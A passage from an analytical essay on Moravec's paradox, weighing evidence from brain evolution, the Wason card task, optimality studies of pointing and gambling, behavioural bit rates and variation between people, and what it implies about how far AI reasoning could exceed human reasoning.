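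That conclusion is too strong, because two organs can grow together because they depend on each other and still do different jobs, as the heart and lungs do. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also found that the neocortex and the cerebellum changed in relative size on different branches of the family tree, which suggests that different pressures acted on them at different times.

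A structure that controls movement grew unusually fast in the same lineage that developed human reasoning, so the anatomy doesn't fit a simple division between old movement and new thought. Some of the human skill at handling objects may be fairly recent, and some of the machinery for planning may have first evolved for climbing.

### More capacity, not a new ability

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that the main genetic change that set humans apart was an increase in information capacity. They define this as the amount of information per unit of time that the brain can store and pass between its systems for memory, attention, learning and so on. They reject the idea that the difference came from one special adaptation, such as grammar or understanding other minds, or from a collection of such adaptations.

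If they are right, other animals should have partial success at supposedly human tasks and fail as the tasks get more demanding. There are many examples. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one- or two-stage solutions to a puzzle box by watching others, but only three- and four-year-old children learned the three-stage solution. People, macaques and crows can all learn to arrange symbols in nested patterns, though macaques need extra training. Children with better working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, are more likely to see the nested pattern. Even adults have trouble with a sentence like "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has only two levels of nesting.

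A difference in mental capacity can look like a difference in kind. To see that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, a person has to relate four things at once. Someone who can handle only three will fail every time, so a small increase in capacity would make a whole class of problems solvable. Apes and young children usually fail at such comparisons, but both do better if they first learn a symbol for the relation, such as a token that means "same", because the symbol leaves them with less to keep in mind.

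The theory also has a plausible biological mechanism. Before birth, human brains produce cortical neurons for longer than other primates' brains do, and selection could have lengthened that period fairly easily.

But partial success in animals doesn't rule out special human adaptations, because those would also have evolved from older abilities. The theory also risks becoming circular. If a chimpanzee's failure at a task is the only evidence that it lacks capacity, then lack of capacity can't explain the failure. Counts of cortical neurons provide a separate measure of capacity, and they predict how well different species control their impulses and judge quantities, but the link to logic is much less direct.

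On this view, as on Worden's, only the amount of machinery behind human reasoning is recent. Poor arithmetic would then be evidence about reasoning in general. A person multiplying two ten-digit numbers mentally soon has more intermediate results than they can remember, and the same limit would affect anyone trying to follow a long argument or compare many plans.

### The Wason card task

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason published a puzzle that has become a standard test of abstract reasoning. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The solver must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule.

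The answer is A and 7. Only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule, so what is behind the 4 doesn't matter. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that 5 of the first 128 students got it right. Forty-six per cent chose A and 4, and 33 per cent chose only A.

Now suppose the cards represent four people in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. One person is drinking beer, one is drinking Coke, one is 24 and one is 16. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same. According to *Reason and less*, using a social rule can raise the success rate from around 6 per cent to around 80 per cent.

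Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, attributed the improvement to evolution. Cooperation breaks down if people can take benefits without giving anything in return, so selection should have favoured an ability to spot cheaters. In one experiment, men of an imaginary tribe could eat cassava root, an aphrodisiac, only if they had a facial tattoo. Most participants correctly checked the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo even though the rule was new to them, so familiarity can't fully explain the improvement.

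Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, argue that the task hardly measures reasoning at all. In their account, people understand the question, form an impression of which cards are relevant, and choose those. A social rule happens to direct attention to the right cards because it makes people think of rule-breakers. If so, other stories that direct attention in the same way should work just as well, and a social rule should stop working when the story directs attention elsewhere. Experiments found both effects:

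| Version of the task | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A prince boasts that everyone of working age in his country has a job | 70% |
| The same prince remarks that people over 65 have no job | 25% |
| Check whether travellers obeyed a rule requiring cholera vaccination | 62% |
| The rule no longer applies; check whether misinformed travellers obeyed it anyway | 15% |

The prince's boast makes people look for the unemployed, even though it isn't a social contract and nobody is cheating. In the last version, 71 per cent chose the cards of travellers who might have followed the rule, which is the mistake people usually make when the cards show letters and numbers.

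Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) replied that a general sense of relevance and a specialized cheater detector could both exist, with the specialized system taking over whenever a problem involves a social contract. In *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence* (2010), Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby reported later experiments in which people looked for violations of such rules much less when the violations were accidental, brought no benefit or would be difficult to commit. A cheater detector should produce this pattern, but the result is weaker evidence against Sperber and Girotto, because most people also find an innocent mistake less relevant than a deliberate fraud.

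Individual differences offer another test. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) gave 112 people 70 versions of the card task. They did better on social exchanges and on rules about avoiding danger than on arbitrary rules. But people who did well on one type tended to do well on the others, and a single factor that correlated with general intelligence accounted for much of the variation. If a separate mechanism alone handled social rules, skill with them should correlate only weakly with skill at arbitrary ones. The correlation might partly reflect careful reading, though, which helps with every version.

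*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) tested several language models and people on new versions of the card task. Both did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, and the large models generally did better than the people. Language models have no evolved cheater detector, so general learning is enough to produce this kind of advantage. However, people may have acquired theirs differently, and the models learned from text by authors who care a great deal about cheating.

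On any of these explanations, the version with letters and numbers is a poor measure of how well people reason in ordinary life. It measures the ability to apply a rule whatever its content, which people are remarkably bad at. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which even academic mathematicians solved this version less than half the time. This result supports Moravec's low opinion of deliberate, formal reasoning, but it doesn't apply to the reasoning people use to catch someone breaking a promise.

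### Reasoning, common sense and bodies

Narayanan accepts Moravec's point that abstract reasoning rests on much older abilities, but questions whether it is a separate skill. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he suggests that nothing may be left to learn separately once we set those abilities aside, and that there may not even be one general skill called reasoning. If he is right, it makes no sense to call the older abilities highly refined and reasoning primitive, since they are parts of the same thing.

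Human errors in logic fit his suggestion. Many people who are told that all students read, and that some readers write essays, conclude that some students write essays. This doesn't follow, because the essay writers might all be non-students. The mistake is much easier to see if we replace "write essays" with "are professors". In an earlier experiment that Lampinen and colleagues describe, people accepted invalid arguments about 90 per cent of the time when the conclusion was believable. They were using their knowledge of the world in a task that called for logic alone.

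An obvious reply to Narayanan is that language models have learned to reason without a body. They have settled famous conjectures in mathematics, and at least one model that did so was very bad at simple visual puzzles. Good reasoning therefore doesn't seem to require a body or good vision.

The reply succeeds against the claim that a reasoner needs its own sensorimotor experience, but it is weaker against the claim that reasoning needs common sense. The models learned from text written by people with bodies, which contains many everyday physical facts, such as that cups fall and doors stick. Lampinen and colleagues found that models, like people, judge arguments partly by whether the conclusion is believable, so their reasoning also depends partly on their knowledge of the world.

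Older machines show that formal procedures in closed domains can work without common sense. A pocket calculator has none and does long division without error, and the Logic Theorist proved theorems with no other knowledge built in. Legal argument and medical diagnosis probably do depend on common sense.

Machines can do arithmetic without any visual system, but this doesn't show how people reason. A child learns to add with a brain that evolved for seeing, moving and living with others. Abstract reasoning could be separable from these older abilities in principle and still depend on them in every human being.

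### The reasoning that selection favoured

If arithmetic and chess are cultural procedures, people's poor performance at them is weak evidence of how well people work out why a trap failed, what a rival is planning or how to cross a river. Those problems affected survival, so selection may have greatly improved the reasoning they require.

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, argue that general intelligence evolved to solve new problems. Over the past million years, parts of Europe switched repeatedly between moist forest and cold, dry steppe, and some changes between glacial and warm conditions took only decades. An inherited response to one habitat would often have been useless in the next. Chiappe and MacDonald point out that human brains grew most when the climate varied most, though the timing alone doesn't show that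 one caused the other.

Some researchers also see the beginnings of practical reasoning in other animals. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. To get it, a raven had to pull up some string with its beak, hold it down with a foot and repeat this several times. Some ravens did so soon after they first saw the problem, without gradual trial and error. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago, so either this kind of problem solving is very old or it evolved at least twice, which would suggest that selection can produce it without much difficulty. Neither possibility fits the idea that practical reasoning is a recent human ability.

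Cosmides and Tooby doubt that selection could have favoured an all-purpose reasoner, because general methods leave too many possibilities to search. With ten options at each of ten steps, there are ten billion plans. Chiappe and MacDonald reply that motives such as hunger and fear narrow the search. A hungry child considers only actions that might lead to food. Motives give the child a goal but don't identify the best of the remaining plans, so some specialized knowledge is probably necessary too.

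The two sides disagree about whether selection produced a general reasoner or many specialized ones, but both expect that it acted strongly on some kinds of human reasoning. To find out how good people are at those kinds of reasoning, researchers would have to compare them with machines at tasks such as repairing an unfamiliar tool, planning a journey with uncertain supplies or judging whether a partner will keep a bargain.

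## Comparing movement and reasoning directly in people

Psychologists can compare movement with reasoning without using machines, by calculating the best possible score on a task and measuring how close people come to it. If selection has refined sensorimotor skill further than reasoning, people should come closer to the best score when they move than when they reason. For about ten years, the published results seemed to fit this prediction. People pointing at targets on a screen won nearly as many points as they could have, while people choosing between money gambles made well-known mistakes. Jarvstad (2012) wrote in *The optimality of perception and cognition* that such a gap would mean early humans chose their footing on rough ground far more wisely than they chose which animals to hunt.

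### Where to point

The pointing results began with experiments that Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy published in 2003. A reward circle on a touch screen partly overlaps a penalty circle. Touching the reward circle wins points, touching the penalty circle loses points, and touching the overlap does both. People have less than a second to reach the screen, so their finger lands only near the point they aim at. Aiming at the middle of the reward circle gives the best chance of hitting it, but some touches then land in the penalty circle.

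In *Are perceptuo-motor decisions really more optimal than cognitive decisions?*, Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues (2014) worked out the chances for one of the original participants, whose touches scattered around the aim point with a standard deviation of about 3.8 millimetres. The reward and the penalty were both 100 points, so a touch on the overlap scored zero.

| Aim point | Hits reward only | Hits both | Hits penalty only | Expected points | Share of the best |
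|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the reward circle | 86% | 7% | 2% | 84 | 95% |
| Slightly away from the penalty | 88% | 3% | 0% | 88 | 100% |
| Further away | 85% | 1% | 0% | 85 | 97% |
| Much further away | 63% | 0% | 0% | 63 | 72% |

The best aim moves further from the penalty as the hand becomes less accurate. This is easiest to calculate with strips instead of circles. Suppose a reward strip of width *w* lies beside a wide penalty strip, a hit on the first wins *R* points, a hit on the second loses *P*, and touches follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. Moving the aim away from the penalty gains *R* + *P* for each touch that crosses from the penalty into the reward, and loses *R* for each touch that now overshoots the far edge. The two effects balance when the aim is

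*σ*² × ln((*R* + *P*)/*R*) / *w*

from the middle of the reward strip. With a strip 18 millimetres wide and 100 points for both reward and penalty, a person with a scatter of 4 millimetres should aim 0.6 millimetres off centre. Someone with twice the scatter should aim 2.5 millimetres off, four times as far. Raising the penalty to 500 points increases these distances to 1.6 and 6.4 millimetres. To aim well, people therefore have to take account of their own inaccuracy, though few could say how large it is.

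Researchers measure how widely a participant's touches scatter and find the aim that would earn the most with that scatter. They then simulate an ideal performer who has the same scatter but always uses the best aim. Efficiency is the participant's earnings divided by the ideal performer's average earnings, and here it does not refer to how much of the brain's computing power a task uses. Because the ideal performer's score also varies by chance, researchers repeat the simulated experiment many times, for example 100,000. They class a participant as suboptimal only if the participant earned less than the range containing 95 per cent of the simulated scores.

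Trommershäuser and colleagues found that people's performance was often indistinguishable from the ideal. In Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007), *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, the value of a target fell steadily to zero, so people had to weigh speed against accuracy. The performance of 13 of the 16 participants was indistinguishable from optimal. People did worse when they had to plan two movements together. In Wu, Dal Martello and Maloney (2009), *Sub-Optimal Allocation of Time in Sequential Movements*, participants had to touch two targets in order within a single time limit, and they divided the time between them badly.

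### What a famous mistake costs

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the classic evidence of bad choices between gambles in 1979. Most people prefer 3,000 pounds for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. But most also prefer a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. If *u* is how much a person values a sum, the first choice implies

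*u*(3,000) > 0.8 × *u*(4,000),

and dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × *u*(3,000) > 0.2 × *u*(4,000),

which contradicts the second choice. No consistent way of valuing money fits both preferences, however much the person dislikes risk.

The mistake reduces expected winnings only slightly, though. The certain 3,000 is worth 200 less than the average payout of the rejected gamble, and in the second pair the person chooses the better option. Over both choices, the person's expected winnings are 3,800, or 95 per cent of the possible 4,000. Someone who ignores the penalty circle in the pointing task and aims at the middle of the reward gets the same share of the possible winnings.

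Movement researchers had measured how much people lost, while gambling researchers had checked whether people broke rules of rational choice. In Jarvstad's thesis, human choices look good by the first standard and rather poor by the second, whether people are pointing or reasoning. Pointing experiments also usually give people hundreds of attempts and show them the result of each, whereas people in the gambling studies typically made each choice once, from numbers on paper, and never found out what would have happened.

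### Turning gambles into targets

Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009), in *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task*, gave the same people the same gambles both as stated odds and as targets to hit. They first trained people to hit a target quickly and measured the scatter of their touches. They could then calculate how wide a target had to be for a given person to hit it, say, 60 per cent of the time. This let them turn a choice between "a 60 per cent chance of $36" and "a 72 per cent chance of $30" into a choice between two targets with those prizes.

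People took more risks with targets than with written gambles. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues estimated how each person distorted probabilities, using the formula

*w*(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)^*γ*),

where *p* is the true probability and *w* is the weight the person gives it. If *γ* is 1, there is no distortion. If it is 0.7, the person treats a 20 per cent chance like 25 per cent and an 80 per cent chance like 70. If it is 1.3, the two chances count as about 16 and 87 per cent. With written gambles, people gave too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. With targets they did the opposite. They valued the money itself in much the same way in both tasks.

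This difference between the tasks is real, but it doesn't mean people did better at movement, because they distorted probabilities in both. The choices are also a poor measure of how much money the distortions cost people. Of the 120 choices that Wu (2009) lists in the supporting information, 64 are between gambles with the same average payout, such as a 24 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $36, so choosing either one loses no money on average.

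Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues (2013), in *Perceptuo-motor, cognitive, and description-based decision-making seem equally good*, matched the tasks more fully and added a mental one. People practised pointing at targets and mental arithmetic while the researchers recorded how often they succeeded at each level of difficulty. They then chose between two targets, two arithmetic problems or two written gambles, with the chances of success matched across all three tasks. They received no feedback on these choices, but one choice counted for real money at the end. According to a 2015 summary under the same title, people made about the same proportion of best choices in all three tasks, and chose better when more was at stake. Farmer, El-Deredy and colleagues (2015), in *The attraction effect in motor planning decisions*, put efficiency at about 92 per cent for both the pointing and the written gambles.

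The experiment also offered an explanation for the opposite distortions that Wu and colleagues had found. Jarvstad and colleagues had asked people which targets they expected to hit half the time, three-quarters of the time and so on. When the researchers used these beliefs instead of the true chances, people weighted small probabilities similarly across the tasks. People had misjudged their own aim, and Wu's method had counted their error as a distortion of probability.

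Farmer and colleagues then tested whether a standard reasoning error also affects movement. In the attraction effect, people choosing between two options pick one of them more often when a clearly worse version of it is added. Sixty-one students chose between a 70 per cent chance of £20 and a 30 per cent chance of £75, alongside a decoy that was 15 percentage points less likely to win than one of them and worth £5 less. The effect was about the same size whether the gambles appeared as numbers or as targets. The students chose between the targets without pointing at them, so the error concerns planning a movement rather than carrying it out.

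Even matched tasks differ in how they present the chance of success. *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* points out that people see it as the width of a bar in the pointing version and read it as a number in the gambling version. A difference between the two versions could therefore come from the presentation, even if people are equally good at dealing with uncertainty from their own movements and from a gamble.

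### Why the verdict depends on the task

Jarvstad and colleagues showed in 2014 that conclusions about whether people move optimally can easily change from one experiment to the next. In two experiments with eight people each, participants chose between a small target worth 100 points and a large one worth less, then had 550 milliseconds to hit the one they chose. They lost 25 points if they missed. Six people in the first experiment were statistically indistinguishable from optimal, but only one in the second was.

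The two groups had similar efficiencies. The targets in the second experiment were larger and at different distances, and the large one was worth 75 points instead of 50. These changes made the ideal performer's score depend less on luck, so an equally small shortfall was enough to class a person as suboptimal.

An example from the same work shows how rewards alone can cause this. In one version of a task, the best targets pay 259 and 10 points. In another they pay 115 and 100. In both, a person hits the more valuable target half the time and the other 80 per cent of the time, and loses 5 points for a miss. The expected total for one attempt at each is 134 points in both versions:

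0.5 × 259 − 0.5 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 134,

0.5 × 115 − 0.5 × 5 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 5 = 134.

But the first version depends heavily on one large prize. With 40 attempts at each target, the range of scores that count as optimal is about 80 points wide in the first version and 45 in the second, so a careless person is much more likely to pass as optimal in the first.

People also pointed less accurately than they could have. They reached near targets sooner than they needed to, and scattered their touches more widely when the target was large. In a follow-up, three of five people hit small and large targets with equal precision when asked to. The usual method ignores this loss because it gives the ideal performer the scatter people showed, not the smallest scatter they could manage. Counting the loss lowered people's measured efficiency by about two percentage points on average.

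### Seeing badly and guessing well

Perception also has a long record of errors. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making*, describe eight kinds. For example, if a faint signal is present on most trials, people should report it on weaker evidence than if it is rare. They adjust, but usually too little. They also trade speed against accuracy badly, give the wrong weights to information from different senses, and are too confident or not confident enough in what they saw. Rahnev and Denison set out to collect failures, so we can't use their review to estimate how often perception is suboptimal. But it shows that errors like those in gambling studies also occur in an ability hundreds of millions of years old.

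Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, found judgements that came close to the ideal in the kind of task where people had a reputation for reasoning badly. They gave people a single fact and asked for a prediction: a film has taken $40 million so far, so how much will it take in total? The best answer depends on how such quantities usually vary. Suppose the number of films with total takings *T* falls in proportion to *T*^−*k*, and the film could equally well be at any point in its run. The chance that its total exceeds *x*, given takings of *t* so far, is then (*t*/*x*)^*k*. Setting this to one half gives the middle guess,

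*x* = *t* × 2^(1/*k*).

If *k* is 1.5, the best guess for the film is about $63 million. Human lifespans need a different rule, because they cluster around an average. A good prediction is that an 18-year-old will live an ordinary lifespan and a 90-year-old will live a few more years.

People switched between such rules appropriately, and for most quantities their median guess was close to the best one. They did badly on the reigns of pharaohs, apparently because they overestimated how long pharaohs ruled. This was a stricter test than pointing because the ideal predictions were based on real statistics about films and lifespans instead of each participant's mistaken beliefs.

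However, the median of a group's answers can be much more accurate than the individual answers. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed in 2008 that the group's answers would look much the same if each person remembered only a few examples. One person might remember a film that ran for months and another a film that closed early, and their errors would largely cancel. So the group results show that people use suitable knowledge for everyday predictions, but not that each individual reasons almost perfectly.

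### A steady hand and a good aim

Efficiency measures how well people use their abilities, not how good those abilities are. In the strip version of the pointing task, for example, two people might have a scatter of 4 and 8 millimetres. If each aims at the best point for their own scatter, the first can expect 97 points per attempt and the second 64, but both have an efficiency of 100 per cent.

In one experiment in Jarvstad's thesis, five people judged motion, did mental arithmetic and mentally rotated shapes, deciding how long to spend on each problem. They chose their timing almost equally well in all three tasks. But someone who needs ten seconds for a sum can time the work perfectly and still be far slower than a calculator. The participants also made similar mistakes across the tasks, with one consistently too hasty and two slightly too cautious, which suggests that they used the same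 decision process for all three.

The matched experiments are therefore good evidence against one version of Moravec's claim, that people make better decisions about movement than about abstract matters. They are much weaker evidence about the version his argument needs, that selection refined the machinery for seeing and moving. Most of that refinement would show up as a small scatter, but the experiments compare people with an ideal performer that has the same scatter, so the score doesn't measure it.

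A stricter ideal would have no scatter at all. People fall short of that standard at both pointing and arithmetic, and a factory robot comes closer at pointing, returning to a known point within a small fraction of a millimetre. But this standard doesn't account for the limits of muscles and nerves, so it measures the room for improvement, not how close selection has come to the best available body. To measure that, researchers would need two figures that nobody knows: the smallest scatter any human-like arm could achieve in the time allowed, and the fewest errors any human-like brain could make in a sum.

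The usual ideal is also unrealistic because it finds the best plan as if planning took no time or effort. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* describes a pointing experiment that instead compares people with an ideal performer who can do only a limited amount of planning. Researchers varied the time allowed before moving as a proxy for how much people could plan. By this standard, a slightly wrong aim may be the right choice for someone with a fifth of a second to think. Allowing for limited thinking would also improve people's scores at reasoning, where the best answer often takes much longer to find.

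### Ten bits a second

Another way to compare movement and reasoning is to count how much information people produce. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, whatever the activity. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A good typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

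Other activities give similar figures. A Rubik's cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. One expert studied a cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, a rate of about 12 bits a second. Professional players of the video game *StarCraft* reach about 10 bits a second, and people in laboratory tests of fast, accurate movement reach 10 to 12. The senses take in far more, about a billion bits a second.

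If selection had refined movement far more than thought, we might expect skilled movement to carry far more information than skilled thinking, but in these figures it doesn't. Most of the activities mix the two, though. In typing, for example, a slow choice of words could hold back fast fingers. The laboratory movement tests mix them less, but they count only which target a person hits and how precisely, not the many muscle adjustments that keep the arm stable and the body upright. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski made this objection in 2025, arguing that the brain handles much more than 10 bits a second when it controls the body without conscious thought. The low rate describes deliberate behaviour, so it leaves out most of the part of movement that Moravec thought most refined.

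Bits also measure how many options a person chooses among, not how good the choice is. Picking one of 32 legal chess moves takes at most five bits, whether the player is Kasparov or a beginner. So even if movement and reasoning had the same bit rate, one could be close to the best possible and the other very poor.

### Do large differences between people mark weak selection?

Erdil proposes a third measure, how much people differ. He argues that nobody's genes make their metabolism ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. If heavy selection removes differences, the wide spread in mathematical ability suggests that selection has done little to improve it. Erdil would compare the best people with the median person after equal training, and he treats the result as one signal among several.

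The reasoning works well for a single gene, because selection spreads the better variant until everyone has it and the difference disappears. But most abilities depend on many genes, and harmful mutations keep appearing in all of them. Suppose a gene picks up a harmful mutation once in 100,000 copies per generation, and each mutation reduces the number of surviving children by 1 per cent. Selection removes the mutations as fast as they appear when about one copy in 1,000 is harmful. Since people have two copies of each gene, the average person carries 0.2 harmful copies if an ability depends on 100 genes, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. If it depends on 5,000 genes, the average is 10 and the standard deviation about 3.2. If each mutation does the same damage, people differ about seven times as much in the second ability, though selection on each gene is equally strong.

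Evidence from other animals also goes against a simple form of Erdil's rule. David Houle's *Comparing Evolvability and Variability of Quantitative Traits* (1992) compared the genetic variation in many traits relative to their averages. Traits closely tied to reproduction, such as the number of eggs a female lays, varied more than body measurements did. Selection acts very strongly on the number of offspring, so by Erdil's rule that number should vary least. One likely reason for the high variation is that very many genes affect fertility, since almost anything that goes wrong in an animal reduces it. The same could be true of reasoning, since a large share of human genes are active in the brain.

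Face recognition is a counterexample to the idea that people vary little in old, useful abilities. Primates have recognized faces for tens of millions of years, but about one person in fifty has severe difficulty with it from childhood, and a few people recognize almost every face they have ever seen. Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues found in 2010 that identical twins' scores on a face memory test correlated at 0.70, against 0.29 for fraternal twins, which means much of the variation is genetic. Speech is much more recent, yet nearly every healthy child learns to speak fluently.

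Data on work output fit Erdil's proposal better. John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch (1990) collected studies of how much output varies among workers in the same job. The standard deviation was 19 per cent of average output in routine jobs, 32 per cent in moderately complex ones and 48 per cent in the most complex, such as professional work. Many routine jobs are manual, and complex ones depend more on reasoning.

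But complex work also combines more abilities, and small differences multiply. Suppose someone's output is the product of six independent abilities, each with a standard deviation of 19 per cent. The standard deviation of the product is

√(1.0361⁶ − 1) ≈ 0.49,

or 49 per cent, almost exactly the figure for the most complex jobs. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, explained differences between researchers this way in 1957. A scientist has to find a good problem, work on it well, notice a result, write it up and so on. Someone who is a third better than a colleague at each of eight such steps will produce ten times as much. A tenfold gap in mathematics therefore doesn't require a large gap in any single ability.

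People also differ because some practise more than others, which is why Erdil wants to hold training time fixed. Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald (2014) combined studies of deliberate practice and found that it accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in performance at games such as chess, 21 per cent in music and 18 per cent in sport. Most of the variation remained unexplained in all three, even in music and sport, which demand fine control of the body. These are shares of the variation within each field, so they don't show whether violinists differ more from one another than chess players do.

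Equal practice doesn't remove genetic differences in movement either. Paul Fox, Scott Hershberger and Thomas Bouchard (1996) had twins who had grown up apart practice keeping a stylus on a moving target. Genes explained a larger share of the differences between people after practice than before, probably because practice evened out their earlier experience. The differences themselves could still be very small, even if genes explained most of them.

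The gap between the best people and the median is hard to measure fairly because it depends on the task. Almost everyone can balance well enough to walk across a room, but few can cross a tightrope. Similarly, almost everyone can work out that a wet coat means rain, but few can prove a new theorem. Erdil compares an everyday use of an old ability with an extreme use of a recent one. A better test would train the same people from scratch in juggling and mental arithmetic, for the same number of hours, and compare the best with the median on scales such as catches or correct sums per minute. Even if the spread were much wider in arithmetic, researchers would need to account for the number of genes and separate skills involved before attributing it to weak selection.

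## What the argument implies about intelligence above the human level

Even if selection has left human reasoning far from optimized, the improvement it missed could be in efficiency, such as a brain that reasons just as well on half the food. So the last step of Moravec's argument, from poorly optimized reasoning to the possibility of much better reasoning, needs a further claim about which aspects of reasoning could be much improved.

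### How writers on superintelligence use the argument

In his 1998 paper on computer hardware, Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorization as the lowlands, chess and theorem proving as the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction as the peaks. He compared improving computers to a flood that covers the lowest ground first. In this picture, people are strong only in abilities that long mattered for survival, while the potential of computers is the same across all abilities.

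In 1991 Moravec predicted that reasoning programs would become superhuman. He thought that the parts of the brain devoted to reasoning are "not well organized", but he based the prediction on computers getting faster, so it would hold even if those parts were perfectly organized. It assumes that a millionfold gain in speed makes a program reason much better, and that the areas where programs had caught up with people resemble the rest of reasoning. Moravec had reason to doubt the second assumption, since he judged the average computer of 1991 to be a million times less capable than people at common sense and intuitive problem solving.

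In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon thought it unlikely that humans are near the ceiling of possible intelligence, and that we are more probably just the first creatures this intelligent that happened to evolve. Computers far outperform people at arithmetic and chess, and Muehlhauser and Salamon expected similarly large improvements to be possible in general reasoning. Part of their case was that the brain has physical limits, since it has to fit inside a skull and its signals travel at 75 metres a second or less.

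Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use Moravec's paradox to argue that humans are specialists in survival tasks and seem general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at any important human task and can also do useful things that humans can't. They expect specialized systems to get there, because a system that spreads its capacity over unrelated tasks does each one less well. So they infer that AI can greatly exceed human performance, but not that a single system will be better at everything.

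Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that brains are extremely general, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little time, memory or data. A person could follow Stockfish's program with pencil and paper, but the program plays like Kasparov when it runs at 68 million instructions per second. A person doing one step a second without sleep would need almost eleven years to complete five seconds of that work. Other systems could therefore perform much better than brains, even if brains are general in principle.

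### Three kinds of headroom

"Much better reasoning" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

| Where the room is | Best evidence | What Moravec's paradox adds |
|---|---|---|
| On one narrow task | Calculators and chess engines | Direct support |
| In general reasoning, with the brain's energy and size | Indirect arguments only | Some support, if the evolutionary explanation is right |
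| In general reasoning, with unlimited hardware | Research mathematics in 2026 | Very little |

How far machines can surpass people varies enormously among narrow tasks. *Second Thoughts* suggests that chess partly suits people because it involves strategic patterns that brains handle reasonably well, though it also rewards examining thousands of lines of play. Multiplication offers no such patterns, so machines outperform people by much more than they do at chess.

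A calculator that beats humans at arithmetic doesn't show that anything could reason better than humans in general. If a brain has to do 100 equally important tasks, and its performance at each grows with the square root of the tissue devoted to it, the best plan is to give each task a hundredth of the tissue. A specialist brain of the same size that devotes all its tissue to one task does that task ten times as well, because √100 = 10. A specialist could outperform the first brain this way at any of the 100 tasks, even though no reallocation of tissue could make the first brain better overall.

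People use more mental capacity for arithmetic than it requires. Fixing that inefficiency would make them as good at arithmetic as a calculator but wouldn't improve the rest of their reasoning, and a pocket calculator already provides most of the same benefit.

A system with the brain's size and energy use could reason better than the brain if it had better parts or the same parts in a better arrangement. Physics allows better parts. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, puts the limit for ordinary computing at about 3 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations per joule. If the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10¹³ per joule, about 1/600,000 of the limit. But more efficient parts would help vision as much as reasoning, so this gap is not evidence that reasoning is badly organized. *Brain Efficiency*,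 an essay on how close the brain comes to such limits, covers energy but not how well the brain's learned algorithms suit important tasks.

According to Moravec's evolutionary explanation, selection has had little time to organize the tissue that people reason with. If so, a better arrangement of the same tissue probably exists. The direct test would be a machine that reasoned better than people in every domain on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses, but no such machine exists.

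Forethought suggests, based on an indirect estimate, that software could eventually learn with between 1/10,000 and one ten-billionth of the computing a human brain needs. One of its reasons is that people spend little of their time on focused study. But someone with 12 years of schooling at 1,000 hours a year has spent about a tenth of their waking hours to age 20 in class, so studying all day would bring at most a factor of ten. The remaining factor of a thousand or more would have to come mainly from better teaching material and better algorithms. Forethought points out that evolution searches blindly and that people differ a lot, which makes better algorithms plausible but gives little indication of how much computing they would save.

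Human reasoning biases are similar evidence. In a passage on Muehlhauser's website, the economist Robin Hanson lists them among the facts people cite as evidence that a very powerful AI design remains undiscovered. Hanson is sceptical of this idea. Biases show that human reasoning has faults, but each fault might need its own repair.

With unlimited hardware, AI could reason better than humans even if the brain had no flaws, because a perfectly arranged brain would still be small and slow compared with a building full of processors. Forethought estimates that AI could use about 300,000 times as much energy as it did in 2025 without leaving the Earth. Cantlon and Piantadosi's account of human evolution supports this argument better than Moravec's does. If human reasoning is mostly ape machinery with more capacity, then evolution has already improved reasoning once by adding capacity.

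### Would better reasoning have cost too much?

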